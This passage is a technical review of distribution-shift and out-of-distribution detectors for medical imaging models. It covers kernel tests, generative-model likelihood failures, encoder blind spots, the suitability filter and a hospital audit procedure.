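Joint tests such as MMD need no Bonferroni correction, but they lose power in a different way. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that a fair comparison across dimensions must keep the problem equally hard. They do this by fixing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. In one of their examples, both distributions are bell curves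 with a variance of 1 in each of *d* dimensions, and their averages differ by 1 in a single dimension. The KL divergence is then 0.5 whatever *d* is. With the usual kernel, scaled to the median distance between points,

MMD² ≈ 1 / (*e*(*d* + 2)).

This is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0004 in 1,000. In their simulations, power fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried.

Reddi and colleagues trace the opposite belief partly to the true result that the error in estimating MMD² does not grow with the number of dimensions. But a shift detector has to distinguish MMD² from zero, which becomes harder as the true value shrinks. They do not claim to have settled the question completely.

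A simpler test, based on the squared distance between the two batch averages, illustrates the loss. With 100 examples in each batch, this squared distance varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.09 in 10 dimensions and 0.9 in 1,000. The shift adds 1 to it in both cases, so the test almost always detects the shift in 10 dimensions but only about 30% of the time in 1,000. Separate tests on all 1,000 dimensions, with a Bonferroni correction, would detect it more than 99% of the time, because the whole shift is in one dimension.

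The shape of the shift therefore matters as much as the number of dimensions. If every dimension moves by 1, the KL divergence grows with *d*, and Reddi and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment with this kind of shift found little loss of power. A joint test on raw images is better suited to detecting a scanner's change in contrast across the whole image than a small sign of disease. Complicated relationships between variables are even harder to detect. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports that one distance-based test of dependence has only trivial power in high dimensions when two vectors are related nonlinearly but their components are uncorrelated.

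A domain classifier can learn where to look instead. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, convert its probabilities into an estimate of the KL divergence. Permutation tests on held-out data keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier has little power. They also use the identity

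KL(*x*, *y*) = KL(*x*) + KL(*y*|*x*)

to separate a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. When agreement disappears in the scanner example, the total is 0.83. If *x* includes both the scanner mark and the sign of pneumonia, the whole 0.83 is in the first term, which needs no labels. If *x* is only the mark, it is all in the second term, and estimating that requires labels for the new data.

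### Density models that prefer unfamiliar images

A generative model trained on raw inputs can estimate how probable each input is. Inputs with unusually low probability should be unfamiliar, so a detector can flag them without using a classifier. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) found that this method can fail badly.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports results for Glow, an invertible network that computes an exact probability density, trained on the photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. An image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers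 were more probable under the model by about 3,300 bits per image.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which assigned 2.96 bits to unseen clothing and 1.83 to handwritten digits. Two other kinds of generative model produced the same errors, and stopping the training early did not prevent them. The effect is not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher probability to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

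Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a restricted version of Glow and attributed the gap to the averages and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density. A bell curve, for example, has its highest density at the centre, so images that vary less than the training images around the same average get a higher density.

In many dimensions, samples from a normal distribution almost never fall near its centre, even though the density is highest there. If a sample consists of 3,072 independent standard normal values, it nearly always lies about 55 units from the centre, in a region called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, so an input can be flagged because its density is too high or too low.

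Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. It requires house numbers to be possible but rare draws from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, which is implausible. Zhang and colleagues think the correct density for a house number is zero and that the models have estimated it wrongly.

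Their example shows how small the mistake can be. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have zero probability. If a model assigns 1% of the total probability to the unfamiliar images, each of them has a probability of 1 in a million, while each familiar image has 0.99 in a million. The model still generates a familiar image 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on familiar images falls by only 0.01. Yet it ranks every unfamiliar image as more likely than every familiar one. With only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability to them would produce the same ranking.

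The dispute remains open. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) also attributes the failures to the models, arguing that a model of the wrong form can be expected to assign too high a likelihood to some unfamiliar inputs. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalized typical-set test worked well in the settings where likelihood had failed, and concluded that those failures do not by themselves prove that the models are miscalibrated. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may work by compensating for the models' errors. They also acknowledge that no one can test their assumption that the two kinds of image never overlap.

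The dispute matters less for monitoring than it seems to, because a two-sided test on a batch of likelihoods would easily detect a batch of house numbers. In medicine, *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* reports that generative models located the anomalies that had caused a liver segmentation model to fail.

A perfect density model would still have a blind spot. Zhang and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial exceptions, any score that turns an input into a single number has the same distribution on the original data as on some shifted data. In their example, the old data have two independent coordinates, each following a bell curve around zero. In the new data, the second coordinate changes sign whenever the two signs disagree, so signs that used to agree half the time now always agree. Each coordinate keeps its old distribution, and every point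 stays at the same distance from the centre, so its density under the old distribution does not change either. No test on that density can therefore detect the shift, at any batch size. This shift is the reverse of the scanner example, in which agreement was lost.

### What separately trained encoders miss

Self-supervised encoders avoid the problems of raw pixels by compressing the input, which means that they too discard information. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call one consequence label blindness. Their theorem divides the input into two independent parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and assumes that the encoder's training task depends only on *x*₁. If the representation *z* keeps everything the task needs and minimizes the information-bottleneck objective, then

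*I*(*x*₂; *z*) = 0.

The domain feature collapse theorem from the same group has the same form, but it concerns a classifier that is trained on labels and discards information about the domain, whereas the encoder here is trained without labels and discards whatever determines the label.

Choosing different training images does not help if the choice depends only on *x*₂. Suppose an encoder learns to recognize people whose facial expressions are independent of their identity. Training it only on happy and sad faces would not teach it to detect expressions.

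This theorem relies on the same idealized assumptions as the earlier one. To see whether similar failures occur in practice, Yang and colleagues withheld a random quarter of the classes in three data sets and tested whether detectors could recognize them. The data sets contained images of faces with seven expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over three random choices of classes.

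| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of a classifier trained on the labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR encoder, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Encoder trained to recognize rotations, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Diffusion model, squared reconstruction error | 55.3% | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| CLIPN, which compares images with class names | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

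On all three data sets, the classifier's own outputs beat every encoder trained only on the data set's images. So a detector that is independent of the monitored model can be at a disadvantage when the change concerns the labels the model was trained to predict. Frozen DINOv2 had a similar weakness on withheld classes.

CLIPN builds on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It did well on cars and food but failed on faces, where the best of its three scores reached only 58.7%. Yang and colleagues found that many captions in its training data name a car's make and model, whereas images labeled "angry" include things like a clenched fist.

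The results for faces are the best evidence here that separately trained encoders can share a blind spot. SimCLR, rotation prediction and diffusion have different training tasks, and CLIPN also learned from captions, yet all performed close to chance. Adding a second encoder from another supplier would not necessarily have helped on faces, although adding CLIPN to SimCLR would have helped a lot on cars.

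A poor score does not prove that the encoder has discarded the feature. Yang and colleagues found that in one example the SimCLR network responded weakly to the regions around the mouth and eyebrows, but they did not report training decoders to read the expressions from the embeddings. With an AUROC of 55%, a rank test would need about 520 images in each batch for 80% power, even if every new image showed a withheld expression.

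Keeping more information can also make detection worse, because a general-purpose distance counts all of it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured this on four networks trained on ImageNet. They combined the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images, found the main directions of variation and kept only as many as gave the best detection. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, so a hospital that does not know what will change cannot choose them in advance. Directions chosen for one collection of unfamiliar images also made detection worse on others.

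Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier directly on the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images, and even this classifier could not fully separate the harder collections. A nonlinear classifier might have done better, so their claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any method using those embeddings is too strong. The result is still good evidence that an ImageNet classifier is an unreliable independent encoder.

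The training task can create a predictable blind spot. SimCLR trains on altered copies of images that differ in colour and brightness, among other things, which rewards the network for ignoring changes that a new scanner might cause. The self-supervised encoders tested by Roschewitz and colleagues still detected scanner changes well, so the effect was either weak or outweighed by other differences between scanners. A hospital can only find out which applies to its own encoder by testing it.

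### Which changes deserve an alarm

An independent detector also responds to harmless changes, so some people argue that a detector should respond only to changes that affect the model it protects. The same change can harm one model and leave another unaffected, so whether an image is "too different" depends on the model.

This argument is persuasive, but "what affects the model" can mean either what changes the model's outputs or what changes how often they are correct. A feature that the model ignores cannot change the outputs directly, but it can still determine which of them are wrong, as the scanner example showed.

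Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the model's prediction for input *x* is correct. Under covariate shift,

new accuracy − old accuracy = Σ (*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) *r*(*x*),

where *p* and *q* are the old and new input distributions. A detector that could compare the average of *r* on old and new data would raise exactly the alarms a hospital wants. In the scanner example, *r* is 1 when the mark and the disease agree and 0 when they do not. Its average falls from 0.95 to 0.50 when agreement disappears. Adding white borders leaves it at 0.95.

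To compute *r*, a detector needs every feature that influences the prediction or the label. A detector that uses only the model's representation *Z* can at best estimate the average of *r* among old inputs with the same *Z*, and that average can change without any change in *Z*. So the good case for a detector specific to the model's errors does not justify building it from the model's features.

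Estimating *r* from other features is difficult if the old data contain few of the model's errors. The mark and the disease agree in 95% of the old images, and only the other 5% show how the model fails. If the two always agreed, the old data would contain no errors to learn from.

### Tests that aim at harm

The suitability filter, which Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose, tries to estimate *r* and compare its average.

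1. For a set of labeled old inputs, compute 12 signals, such as the highest softmax probability, the energy and the gap between the two largest logits.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the model's answer is correct.
3. Apply it to a second labeled set of old inputs and to the unlabeled new ones. The average predicted probability estimates the accuracy on each.
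4. Use a one-sided Welch's t-test to check whether the new average is at most a margin *m* below the old one. Return "suitable" if the evidence for this is strong enough, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The null hypothesis of an ordinary shift detector is that the data has not changed. Here the null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than *m*, so too little data gives an "inconclusive" result instead of false reassurance.

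Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with *m* = 0. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. When accuracy had risen by less than 3 points, it often returned "inconclusive", which was more cautious than necessary. The experiments are far from independent, because they reuse 46 batches of new data and three trained models, but they are still good evidence that a model's outputs often contain useful information about its accuracy under natural shifts.

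But all 12 signals are functions of the logits, so the filter has the same blind spot as the outputs. The scanner model gives every image 95% confidence before and after agreement disappears, so the estimated accuracy stays at 95%. With a margin of 5 points, for example, and enough images, the filter would classify the model as suitable even though its true accuracy was 50%.

Pouget and colleagues state the condition that such a case violates. Let δ be the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. The false-positive rate stays below the chosen level if the test replaces *m* with

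*m*′ = *m* + δ(old) − δ(new).

In the scanner example, δ(old) is 0 and δ(new) is 0.45, so a margin of 0.05 becomes −0.40. The estimated accuracy would have to rise by 40 points, which is impossible when it starts at 95%, so the filter would correctly return "inconclusive". But δ(new) is unknown without labels from the new data. Pouget and colleagues say that without this calibration they cannot guarantee anything about false positives.

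They propose that the model's owner periodically collect a small labeled sample to estimate δ(new). On that sample, the corrected test amounts to comparing the measured accuracies, so the outputs add no information. The filter becomes useful again on later unlabeled batches if the error in its estimates has not changed. It is also not designed for label shift, and because it focuses on average accuracy, a gain in one group of patients can hide a loss in another.

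Ginsberg and colleagues proposed a disagreement test for harmful covariate shift. The general idea is to train new classifiers that agree with the monitored model on old data but disagree with it as often as possible on new data. If they can disagree more often on new inputs than on held-out old ones, the old data no longer determine the right answers for the new ones. Pouget and colleagues note that existing tests for harmful shift depend on labels or on ensembles of models, both of which require extra resources.

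Whether a disagreement test has the same blind spot depends on the new classifiers' inputs. In the scanner example, a classifier that uses the sign of pneumonia disagrees with the monitored model on 5% of old images and on 50% of images once the scanner mark and the sign are no longer correlated, so the test would raise an alarm without labels for the new data. If the new classifiers are only new last layers trained on the monitored model's embedding, and that embedding encodes only the scanner mark, they cannot disagree more often than before, and the test misses the shift just as BBSD does.

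Classifiers with access to the raw image may disagree more with the monitored model even when the model's accuracy has not changed. For example, if white borders spread from 10% to 90% of images, a new classifier could give the opposite of the model's answer on every image with a border. Its disagreement with the model would then rise from 10% to 90%. To prevent this, the designer must limit the new classifiers to plausible ways of solving the task, but no test on unlabeled data can confirm that the limits are right.

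### Auditing a detector before relying on it

A hospital can measure many of these weaknesses on its own archive, much as Roschewitz and colleagues did when they changed the mix of patients and scanners. It needs labeled images that neither the model nor the detector was trained on, with at least one recorded attribute, such as the scanner or the patient's sex.

1. Draw a reference set and a recent batch with the same mix of patients, run the detector, and repeat this at least 200 times. The share of runs with an alarm is the false-alarm rate.
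2. Draw new batches in which the attribute is more or less common, but keep the disease rate fixed. The share of these runs with an alarm is the detector's power against this shift.
3. Use the labels to compute the model's accuracy on both kinds of batch.
4. Repeat the comparison with larger batches.

An alarm rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A detector that raises an alarm on 9% of shifted batches could be slightly sensitive to the shift or not sensitive to it, depending on how often it raises an alarm on unshifted batches. Sampling error adds uncertainty, since a true rate of 5% can easily produce an estimate anywhere between 2% and 8% over 200 runs.

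The larger batches help distinguish a detector that responds weakly to a shift from one that does not respond at all. If the shift changes the detector's representation, a suitable test should gain power as batches grow. An alarm rate that stays at the false-alarm rate from 100 images to several thousand suggests that either the representation does not change or the test cannot detect the change. Running a different test on the same representation can show which explanation is correct.

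The change in accuracy shows whether a missed shift matters. If an attribute divides patients into two groups and nothing changes within either group,

change in accuracy = change in the group's share × difference in accuracy between the groups.

When the share of women falls from 44% to 25% and the model is 5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, overall accuracy falls by about 1 point. A hospital might accept a detector that misses this shift. It should be more concerned about one that misses a shift that lowers accuracy by 10 points, or one that raises an alarm on most batches when accuracy has not changed.

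An audit that varies only one attribute at a time will not break a correlation between a shortcut and the disease. The hospital should therefore also resample combinations, for example by adding healthy patients imaged on the portable scanner and sick patients imaged on the fixed one. Such images may be scarce. If 5% of the images in an archive of 10,000 break the usual pattern, only 500 are available, and a batch of 500 in which half the images break the pattern uses 250 of them. Repeated batches would then share many images, so the measured rates would be less certain than if the same number of batches had been drawn independently.

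Resampling cannot reproduce an attribute that nobody recorded or a disease that is not in the archive. To detect a loss of accuracy from either, a hospital needs labels for a random sample of recent cases. Smaller losses take more labels. Twenty are enough to notice that accuracy has fallen from 95% to 50%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 87% with 80% power takes about 670.
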